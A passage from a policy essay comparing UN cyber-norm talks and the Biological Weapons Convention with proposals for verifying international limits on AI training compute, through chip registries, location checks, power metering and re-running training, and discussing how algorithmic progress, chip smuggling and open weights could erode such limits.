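European officials judge the process by other measures. *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls the permanent forum the most significant institutional development in the field for decades. The EU campaigned for the process, so it is not a neutral judge, but EU Cyber Direct makes a better argument. When a forum expires every few years, its members spend much of their time arguing about its successor and can blame a lack of time for poor results. Members of a permanent forum can record what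 each government promised and ask about it the following year. It would be sensible to judge the first cycle by dull tasks, such as making the contact directory work in a crisis, rather than by whether it produces a treaty.

The same analysis acknowledges that deadlines had forced delegates to agree. A review conference four years away may not have that effect. States have also offered only weak evidence so far that they are implementing the norms. At the July plenary, the EU presented examples of how it applies them. These are useful to a government that wants to copy them, but the EU chose the examples itself, and a state that breaks a norm will not include the breach in such a paper.

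James Van de Velde, who worked on American negotiating teams for the START nuclear treaty, thinks the norms do harm. In *Why Cyber Norms are Dumb and Serve Russian Interests*, published in The Cipher Brief, he argues that Russia can plant malicious code in American power grids with little risk of exposure, while the more legalistic United States would feel bound not to do the same. Even when American agencies found Russian code, they would often keep quiet to protect the method they had used to find it.

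His point about secrecy is sound, and it applies to any rule that relies on intelligence agencies to detect breaches. His claim that the norm constrains the United States is weaker. The text he quotes closely matches norm (f) on critical infrastructure, which does not forbid planting code and waiting, so it restrains American preparations as little as Russian ones. He also gives no example of an operation the United States gave up because of a norm. His argument would be much stronger against a voluntary ban on planting code, but states have not agreed to one.

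The UN process has stalled on binding rules for state conduct, but its institutions have grown. "Stalled" doesn't describe limits on capabilities, because the UN groups never began to negotiate any.

### Could states not verify limits, or did they not want them?

The limits may be missing because nobody could have verified them or because the leading states did not want them. Opponents of Russia's treaty have used the first explanation. Pavlova and her co-authors list the opponents' objections, which include that the technology is dual-use and cannot be classified as a weapon, and that Russia and China would not comply.

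But even perfect verification would not resolve the opponents' older objections about existing law and censorship, or their argument that norms needed more time to develop. Pavlova and her co-authors direct two of their complaints at Russian and Chinese motives, but they are equally blunt about major powers in general. They write that those with offensive capabilities "have little interest in restrictions on their freedom of action".

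The behaviour of the treaty's supporters also suggests that verification was not the main obstacle. China praised Russia's outline as a good foundation for new law, but insisted on removing a paragraph about proxies that involved no inspections and would have exposed no secrets. If it had been the main obstacle, one would expect states to be more willing to accept commitments that did not need verification.

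The two explanations are hard to separate, however, because a government may not want a limit if it can't tell whether its rivals are keeping to it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that would accept a verifiable deal rejects an unverifiable one. From the cyber talks alone, we cannot tell such a state from one that would refuse any deal.

In the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, states agreed to a limit on capabilities that they could not verify. The convention is legally binding and forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Its subject is about as dual-use as software. The treaty provides for no inspectors. A party that suspects another can consult that party or complain to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto.

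| Text | Legally binding? | What it asks of states | How others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | No | Avoid certain acts, cooperate and protect their own networks | No agreed procedure |
| Russia's outline, 2023 | It would be | Much the same, plus no interference in internal affairs and no unproven accusations | A mechanism still to be negotiated |
| Cybercrime Convention, 2024 | Yes, after 40 ratifications | Make hacking and fraud crimes, and share evidence | By reading national laws and seeing whether requests get answers |
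| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Not develop, make or hold biological weapons | Annual declarations, consultations and complaints, but no inspectors |

The United States could accept this partly because it was giving up little. Richard Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, after officials concluded that biological weapons added little for a country with nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies, however, use hacking tools every day, and no large power has decided it can do without them. The contrast suggests that a weapon's value can matter more than whether limits on it can be verified, which favours the second explanation.

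Later events favour the first. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and American suspicions remained unproven for years. A scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. States had been able to agree to the ban without inspections, but they could not then find out whether it was working.

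In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that included declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. The first reason could support the view that verification was impossible. The second looks more like the transparency-security trade-off, and critics thought the United States simply did not want visitors.

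States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention as a binding limit even though they could not verify it, so difficulty of verification cannot by itself explain why there is no similar cyber treaty. States could have signed an unverified ban on attacking hospitals, for example, and unwillingness better explains why they did not. But the convention is not evidence that willing governments would have found a way to verify a cap on exploits, which the nature of code makes extremely difficult.

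It also cannot show how governments would have treated an unverified cyber ban if they had never seen the biological one fail. Yeltsin made his admission six years before Russia first raised information weapons at the UN. Western officials who doubted in 1998 that Moscow would honour an unverifiable promise could draw on a recent example that the negotiators of 1972 did not have.

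## From 2021: how computing power could be used to verify limits on AI

Negotiators in the UN cyber talks never reached the question of what an inspector would count. Researchers working on limits for AI started with that question, and most settled on computer chips. People can copy and hide an AI model as easily as an exploit, but they cannot copy the chips used to train it, and training a leading model takes a great many chips.

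### Why chips are easier to count than models

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they manage 40% of their top speed. Together they perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and reach the limit after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

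Such a training run would be hard to hide. Its 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, a typical price in 2023 for the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company NVIDIA. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts their power draw at about 130 megawatts (MW). A cheater could spread the same run over a year and use only about 8,000 chips, which would draw roughly 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that this is about the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find. Analysts recognise data centres mainly by their cooling equipment, but find it much harder to tell from orbit whether the computers inside are training AI. By one estimate, the world already had about 500 data centres above 10 MW in 2023.

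The chips also come from very few firms. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that wanted to count new chips would have to watch only a handful of companies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers whether inspectors could account for electricity, data or algorithms instead of chips. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up so little space that finding them would require far more intrusive searches. Chips are specialised and large enough to avoid both problems.

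### From drones to training runs

An early proposal to inspect AI hardware, in Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021), covers how inspectors could confirm that a person, not an AI system, controls a military drone's decision to fire. No government would let foreign inspectors read all of a drone's software, and they might not understand it anyway, so Mittelsteadt suggested opening only the part that releases the weapon. Inspectors would trace where its commands come from, and would assume that any command from a closed part of the drone might come from AI. They could also look for AI chips and check what these were connected to. After the inspection, a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved code would reveal changes to it, and a sensor could detect changes in the faint radiation that computers emit as they run.

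Mittelsteadt offered these ideas as starting points for engineers. Two of them carried over into later work. One is to inspect only a small part of a system, so that the secrets in the rest stay protected. The other is to use hardware as a visible sign of software that inspectors cannot see.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, applied similar thinking to data centres. Shavit wanted governments to be able to show one another that nobody had used a large number of chips for a forbidden training run. Dual use is a serious obstacle, because training a model for crime takes the same hardware as training one for public benefit, and the two differ at most in code and data. Shavit therefore combined a registry of chips, records the chips generate of their activity, and a way to check those records against the developer's account. The rules could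 then cover the type of training data or the finished model's test scores as well as total compute.

### Registries and location checks

A chip registry lists every AI chip with its owner and location. In Shavit's version, monitors count the chips at the factory, and every firm that handles the unfinished parts signs for them. If a batch disappears, the last firm to sign has to explain the loss. When a chip reaches its buyer, its serial number goes into the registry under the buyer's name. Inspectors later ask to see chips chosen at random, partly to confirm that the owner has not quietly resold them.

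The registry would reveal how much computing power a state has and where it is. An enemy could use this information to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Registering new chips should be fairly easy, though tracing the millions already sold would be harder.

Location checks could save inspectors some visits. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond and no signal can go faster, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km. A chip can seem further away by delaying its reply, but it cannot seem nearer. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored inside it. Anyone who extracted that key could have a different machine answer. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would withstand an attack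 by a state that could take them apart.

This method reveals only a chip's rough location, and it is close to commercial use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says chipmakers could add it through a software update. *5G CATS* (2026) notes that NVIDIA already offers customers optional monitoring that reports whether a chip is inside an authorised region. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips. The bill targets smuggling, however, and location checks cannot show whether a chip in an authorised place is training a forbidden model.

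### Records made by the chips

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many to fit on one chip, so each chip holds a share and updates it at every training step. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, or built-in software, pauses the chip at random moments, copies its share of the weights to the owner's storage, and saves a fingerprint of the copy where the owner cannot alter it. An inspector can later demand the copy that matches the fingerprint. The timing has to be random because an owner who could predict it could load harmless weights just beforehand.

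The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model. But to find out which training run it came from, inspectors need the developer's data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, which are much more sensitive.

Baker and colleagues describe a variant in which the chip signs a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a result. A developer might delete an incriminating certificate, so the chip would also count the certificates it issues. If it had issued 412 and the developer handed over 411, inspectors would know one was missing.

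Parts of this technology exist. Many chips are designed to run only firmware that their maker has approved, and NVIDIA has used firmware to restrict cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. But AI chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and firmware cannot reliably distinguish that work from AI training. Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt until researchers solved this problem.

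The owner also has the chip and plenty of time to attack it. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. One response is to seal the chip in a box with a second, simpler processor that monitors it. Opening the box disables the chip. Engineers could fit such boxes to existing chips and design the second processor for security instead of speed.

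### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Suppose 1% of a country's chips took part in a forbidden run. A check of one random chip has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors would catch the run about 95% of the time. Three hundred checks work about as well for ten million chips as for 100,000, as long as the run used 1% of them. If the run used only 0.1%, the same 300 checks would catch it about 26% of the time, and inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

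A chip that took part may not have made a record, so Shavit allows for that. If inspectors sample once over the period of the run, the formula simplifies to

s ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT)))

where s is the number of checks, p the desired chance of catching the run, q the share of chips it used, f the average number of records each chip makes per day, and T the length of the period in days. Shavit assumes one record every ten days on average. A chip in use for 30 days then has a 95% chance of having made at least one, and the 300 checks rise to about 314.

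Shavit also estimated the staff needed to catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. If there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the run within a month. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips. There are now about 20 million leading AI chips. If each had the speed of an H100, then by Shavit's formula inspectors would need to check about 15,000 chips a year to catch a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

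These numbers hold only if the records are sound and every chip has a chance of being picked. If the cheater trains the model entirely on chips that are missing from the registry, inspectors can't catch it by sampling, however many checks they make.

Shavit's guarantee also covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit. A record made before a run crosses the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped in time. Inspectors can close this gap by looking for runs half the size of those they want to prevent.

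### Network taps

Chips that are training a model together constantly exchange updates, whereas a finished model that answers users' questions mostly receives and sends text. Analysts would use network taps, which copy data as it passes between machines, and compare the copies with the traffic that the developer's declared work should have produced.

The volume of data is part of the difficulty. Connections between servers can carry about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, and connections between individual chips can be ten times faster. The taps could keep only random samples. Baker and colleagues call it an unsolved problem to tell from such samples whether the chips ran only the declared program. Tapping the links between individual chips would also require redesigning some of the most advanced and secret parts of the hardware.

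Raw traffic can contain the model's weights and users' private data, so a tap with a hidden transmitter could be used to steal them. Both sides would have to approve the design, scan the devices and take some of them apart. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a less revealing version, still only a schematic design, in which a device at the edge of the data centre fingerprints and time-stamps everything that enters or leaves. If inspectors later ask about a particular day, the owner has to show that its declared work matches that day's fingerprints.

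Inspectors could also restrict the traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the updates needed for a large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, without needing to see any code. This may be the most practical way to permit the use of AI while preventing large training runs, because it works with existing equipment. But it would hinder legitimate services that handle images or video, and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

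### Power measurement

A meter on the electricity supply exposes the fewest secrets but also proves little, because it shows roughly how hard the chips are working and little about what they are doing. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which found no published study of how often they would raise false alarms. A cheater can also disguise training as ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart think this might raise the cost of training by 20%, which a determined state could afford.

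In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much hidden computation a power record fails to rule out. They used NVIDIA's A100, an older AI chip, and expressed the result as a share of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case it was 116%, so the record ruled out nothing. A cheater who arranged the hidden work to match the expected energy use could conceal at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% when the inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the conditions they had observed and the cheater faced the tightest restrictions.

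If the same shares applied in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a cheater who could hide 41% of capacity could finish a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 28 days. A cheater who could hide only 5.9% would need more than six months, which would give other states time to notice and respond. But reducing the share to 5.9% requires access to the developer's work, so the developer has to give up some secrecy. The two percentages illustrate the transparency-security trade-off, but only for one type of chip in a laboratory.

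Researchers are collecting data on newer chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites detailed recordings of the current that NVIDIA's H200 draws, including some made while training was hidden inside declared work.

Power readings are convincing only for verifying a complete shutdown. A data centre that draws no power is not training anything, so states could verify a shutdown almost immediately. A shutdown would also stop all the useful work the chips were doing, and Koopmanschap and Barten treat it as a last resort.

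### Re-running part of the work

The most informative check is to repeat some of the training. The developer keeps a transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random. For each one they load the saved weights, run the recorded data and compare the result with the next saved copy. Small hardware differences prevent an exact match, so they accept the transcript if

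‖W − W′‖ < ε

where W is the developer's saved copy, W′ is the inspectors' result and ε is a small tolerance. If the transcript has 1,000 intervals and the inspectors repeat ten, they use only 1% of the compute that the original run needed.

A cheater might invent a transcript, and researchers have already fooled early versions of this test. Shavit proposed several defences. Developers could register a fingerprint of their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot yet know which weights the chips will record. They could also be required to start every run from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, which would stop them from presenting one long forbidden run as several short ones, each starting where the last stopped. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Registering the data in advance does not work for methods in which the model generates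 its own data during training. Nobody had proved that any version of the test was secure.

The transcript contains almost everything a competitor would want to steal. Inspectors would therefore repeat the work in a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers cut off from outside networks. In one version, the inspecting side supplies and guards the machines, while the developer controls what information leaves, ideally only a yes or no. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order".

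Once inspectors can confirm declared work, they can subtract it from the total computation the chips could have done. At 40% of top speed, the 100,000 chips perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. If confirmed work accounts for 95% of that, only about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP remains unexplained, which is a twentieth of the limit. At that rate, the unexplained computation would add up to enough for a forbidden run after about 20 months, so inspectors would have to keep a running total. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheater could try to hide other work in the difference.

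### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Human inspectors could start with very little new technology by counting chips, comparing serial numbers, looking for signs of tampering and installing cameras. If the owner did not want foreigners in the building, it could remove the storage from selected chips and send them to a neutral site. Inspectors could also read the code the chips are running, which would answer many of the hardest questions. But Scher and Thiergart expect that governments may come to guard this code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons.

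Employees may already know whether their company is cheating. Baker and colleagues propose that some employees see parts of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. These employees could report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward. Narrow questions would limit how many other secrets they revealed. A large project has many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Employees might also notice attempts to defeat the technical checks, such as a change to a chip's design.

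It is unclear how well whistleblowers and interviews would work against a state. The Soviet biological weapons programme had tens of thousands of potential witnesses and still stayed largely secret for years. A government could also give the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team, which could shrink further as AI does more of the engineering. Both measures are still worth having because states can introduce them quickly and cheaply, but relying on them alone would be rash.

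### What three reports found feasible

Scher and Thiergart rated dozens of verification mechanisms in November 2024. They assumed that governments wanted an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They said they had low confidence in most of their estimates.

| Mechanism | Technical difficulty | Time to design and introduce |
|---|---|---|
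| Registry of chips and owners | No major hurdle | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | No major hurdle | Under 1 year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | No major hurdle | Under 1 year |
| Power and network sensors | No major hurdle | 1–3 years |
| Location checks by response time | No major hurdle | 2–4 years |
| Partial re-running | Some innovation needed | 1–5 years |
| Sealed monitoring devices | Some innovation needed | 2–5 years |

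They concluded that states could probably verify many agreements even if verification were needed very soon. Most of the mechanisms were not ready, but inspectors with enough access could often make up for missing technology.

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and described six largely separate layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors combined with re-running computations, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. They think that each layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. But they expected that states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress.

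The cost depends heavily on whether existing chips are secure enough. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips of all types that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Attaching sensors or taps should be cheaper, but precise monitoring might require millions of them, one for every chip.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues, a larger group led from Oxford, judged less encouragingly that states could not verify rules on computing in data centres if they introduced them now, but could after five years of serious effort. States would need to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides had checked, which would take major investment. For AI-controlled weapons, the problem Mittelsteadt had started with, the group expected only limited verification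 even after five years.

The near-term disagreement is mostly about inspectors' access. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work without exposing it. Scher and Thiergart were more willing to let inspectors in. States that opened their data centres could begin verifying some limits within a year, while states that insisted on secrecy would have to wait for better technology.

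The reports' agreement that verification is achievable is weaker evidence than it looks. Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy specialist, worked on both that report and the six-layer study. All three groups were mostly judging designs that nobody had built or tested against a determined opponent. Research funding was also small for a problem of this size. In 2024 funders granted $4.1 million for work on sealed monitoring devices, about the price of 140 H100s.

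## From 2023: whether limits on compute would still limit capability

Suppose inspectors can show that no state has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Governments would have agreed to this limit because they worry about what models can do, such as breaking into power grids, but training compute is only a rough guide to that. If models could gain these abilities with less compute, states could keep to the limit and still end up with the models they wanted to prevent.

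### How the link loosens

A compute threshold is useful because more training compute generally makes a model better. But developers can also improve models with better algorithms or better training data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, an American research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that data may account for most of the savings in compute that people usually credit to algorithms.

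Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3% of the compute used to train the original. Distillation requires an existing large model, but a treaty signed today would come after many have been trained.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Developers have used it to make "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. On some benchmarks, these were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 but took less compute to train, because OpenAI concentrated on this later stage of training and applied it to a smaller model. Inspectors could count the compute used for reinforcement learning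 too. The treaty would have to say whether a developer who starts from an existing model must add the compute someone else used to train it.

A training threshold doesn't count the compute people use to run a finished model. A reasoning model often does better if it works on a question for longer, so its owner can gain some extra ability after training by using more compute. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that gaining a dangerous amount of extra ability this way might still take a large cluster of chips, which inspectors would already be watching.

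### A fixed threshold over five years

Imagine that on the day states sign the treaty, a model needs exactly 10²⁶ FLOP of training to learn to attack a power grid without human help. If the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = 10²⁶ / rᵗ

The table shows the result for two values of r, and the number of chips that could do the training in 29 days if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second.

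| Years after signing | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | Chips | FLOP needed, falling tenfold a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 33,000 | 10²⁵ | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,700 | 10²³ | 100 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 410 | 10²¹ | 1 |

Within a year of signing, anyone with 33,000 chips could lawfully train a model with the forbidden ability. States could lower the threshold every year, but then inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller runs. After three years at the threefold rate, the run would draw about 5 megawatts, less than the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find. Inspectors would also need many more random checks. With 20 million chips in the world, and assuming every chip records its work, they would need about 600 checks for a 95% chance of catching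 the run in the first year and about 146,000 after five years.

### How fast the requirement is falling

The threefold rate comes from a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports the study's result that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval is equivalent to a 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold fall each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, apparently from the same study, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

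Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. For the models with the most efficient algorithms, its central estimate is ninefold, with a range of threefold to 40-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the rate for 2023–2025 at 16-fold to 60-fold. MIRI is an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans, and it argues for acting soon partly because it expects thresholds to erode quickly.

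A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on LessWrong objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for poor efficiency, so later models could easily match them with less. This is a good objection to using 60-fold as a general rate of progress. But treaty negotiators could still run into the same problem, because they might base a threshold on the compute an inefficient model needed when a careful developer could already match it with far less.

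Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's guide and worked on several of these studies, thinks the evidence is poor. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, especially for reinforcement learning, and he accepts that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of his papers estimated. His best guess in February 2026, which he said could easily change, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

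These figures differ from the fall in what users pay. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That fall partly reflects cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions. Developers can also lower the price by using more compute to train a smaller model that costs less to run. The fall in prices is therefore the wrong measure for a negotiator deciding how far to lower a training threshold.

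### Would a cap slow the algorithms too?

The table assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate under a treaty, but there is some evidence that they would not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. The more important was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. In the paper's experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have come from applying these two changes to ever larger runs, and a cap would stop runs from growing.

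Research may also need a lot of compute. A University of Chicago team wrote in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the largest past advances, so these could not simply be scaled up from small versions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability stops rising soon after compute stops growing. But it adds that researchers limited to small runs might then get better at them, as some university groups already do.

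If these studies are right, the later years of the table's tenfold column are far too pessimistic. But the experiments on the Transformer stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusion about modern models extrapolates from them by five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out better data and reinforcement learning. Ho notes that models improved over the year before he wrote, although training compute barely grew. A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress, but it would be imprudent to design a treaty that assumes progress would stop.

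### Chips outside the register

Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, and there is good evidence that many are already missing from official records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China, in breach of American export rules. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of all China's AI compute. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of the 660,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

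About 15% of 660,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The smuggled chips presumably belong to many different buyers, and nobody has shown that a single project controls enough of them for such a run. But the high end of the estimate is more than five times the low end. If China declared its chips under a treaty, American officials could not tell from such figures whether the declaration left out several hundred thousand.

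Smuggled chips are still much easier to trace than exploits. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Customs offices keep no such records of exploits. The smuggling shows how well traders can evade the United States, which has no police in China, but a Chinese government that wanted to comply with a treaty could search its own companies. China might need an American promise not to punish those companies, since every smuggled chip it declared would be evidence of an offence.

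Renting chips brings back a form of the attribution problem. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have trained models in data centres in Thailand and Malaysia. An inspector who finds a forbidden training run in Malaysia has to learn from contracts and company records who ordered it. That should be easier than tracing a hacker, because the data centre's owner normally knows who is paying, but it is harder if the customer is a shell company.

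Chinese AI chip production is small for now. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of NVIDIA's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. But for a treaty, the absolute number of chips matters. Even if a B300 were no faster than an H100, 62,000 of them could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 47 days. Monitors would therefore have to count chips at Chinese factories as well as at TSMC.

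As the total stock of AI chips grows, a register with the same error rate misses more of them each year. The stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and had tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A register that missed 1% of 15 million would miss 150,000, enough for a forbidden run in under three weeks. If the stock triples again, the same 1% error would miss 450,000. Growth has slowed since 2023, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter still doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

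Developers may not need to keep their chips together, either. Leading companies and smaller groups are publishing research on distributed training, which splits a run among separate sites. If it works well enough, a cheater could spread a forbidden run over many clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but thinks a competent adversary might hide the traffic. Lowering the size limit for unmonitored clusters would also help, but it would mean inspecting many more ordinary businesses and universities.

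### Weights that people can copy

A limit on training does not restrict the use of models that already exist. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable disk. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few chips can run it. Someone who steals or downloads a model can therefore use it without appearing in any count of large data centres.

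Many companies publish their models' weights on purpose. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compared such models with the best ones whose weights are private. The institute tested them on short hacking problems and on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out an attack step by step. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as private models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. One long attempt on a simulated network cost roughly $85 with the private model Opus 4.5 and about $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

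The institute cautioned that its networks had no active defenders, and that open models might take longer to match the large jumps in hacking ability that two private models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI put the gap on its own cyber index at six to seven months. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, and users can often remove the safeguards.

Even if a dangerous model had never been published, its developer could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves others along the way. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Unlike an exploit, though, a model needs some specialised chips to run at a useful speed. States could in principle monitor those chips too, but they would have to check small clusters as well as large ones. These difficulties are a strong reason to limit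 training before anyone trains a model that worries governments, though models with worrying hacking abilities may already exist.

### Whose hardware could both sides trust?

Location checks and signed certificates are only as trustworthy as the chip that produces them, and American companies design most AI chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over suspected backdoors (hidden means of outside control) in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors.

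The regulator published no technical proof, and it may have wanted to push Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips. But the general worry is reasonable, because a firmware update from NVIDIA could do more than confirm a chip's location. American inspectors would have similar reason to distrust a certificate signed by a Huawei chip.

American policy has added to the distrust. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider some chip exports to China case by case. On 16 November, the agency tightened controls with a new rule. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to divert them. American companies' own data centres in those countries are exempt. Overseas data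 centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese firms have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule aims to stop firms from "countries of concern" training advanced models on American chips (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

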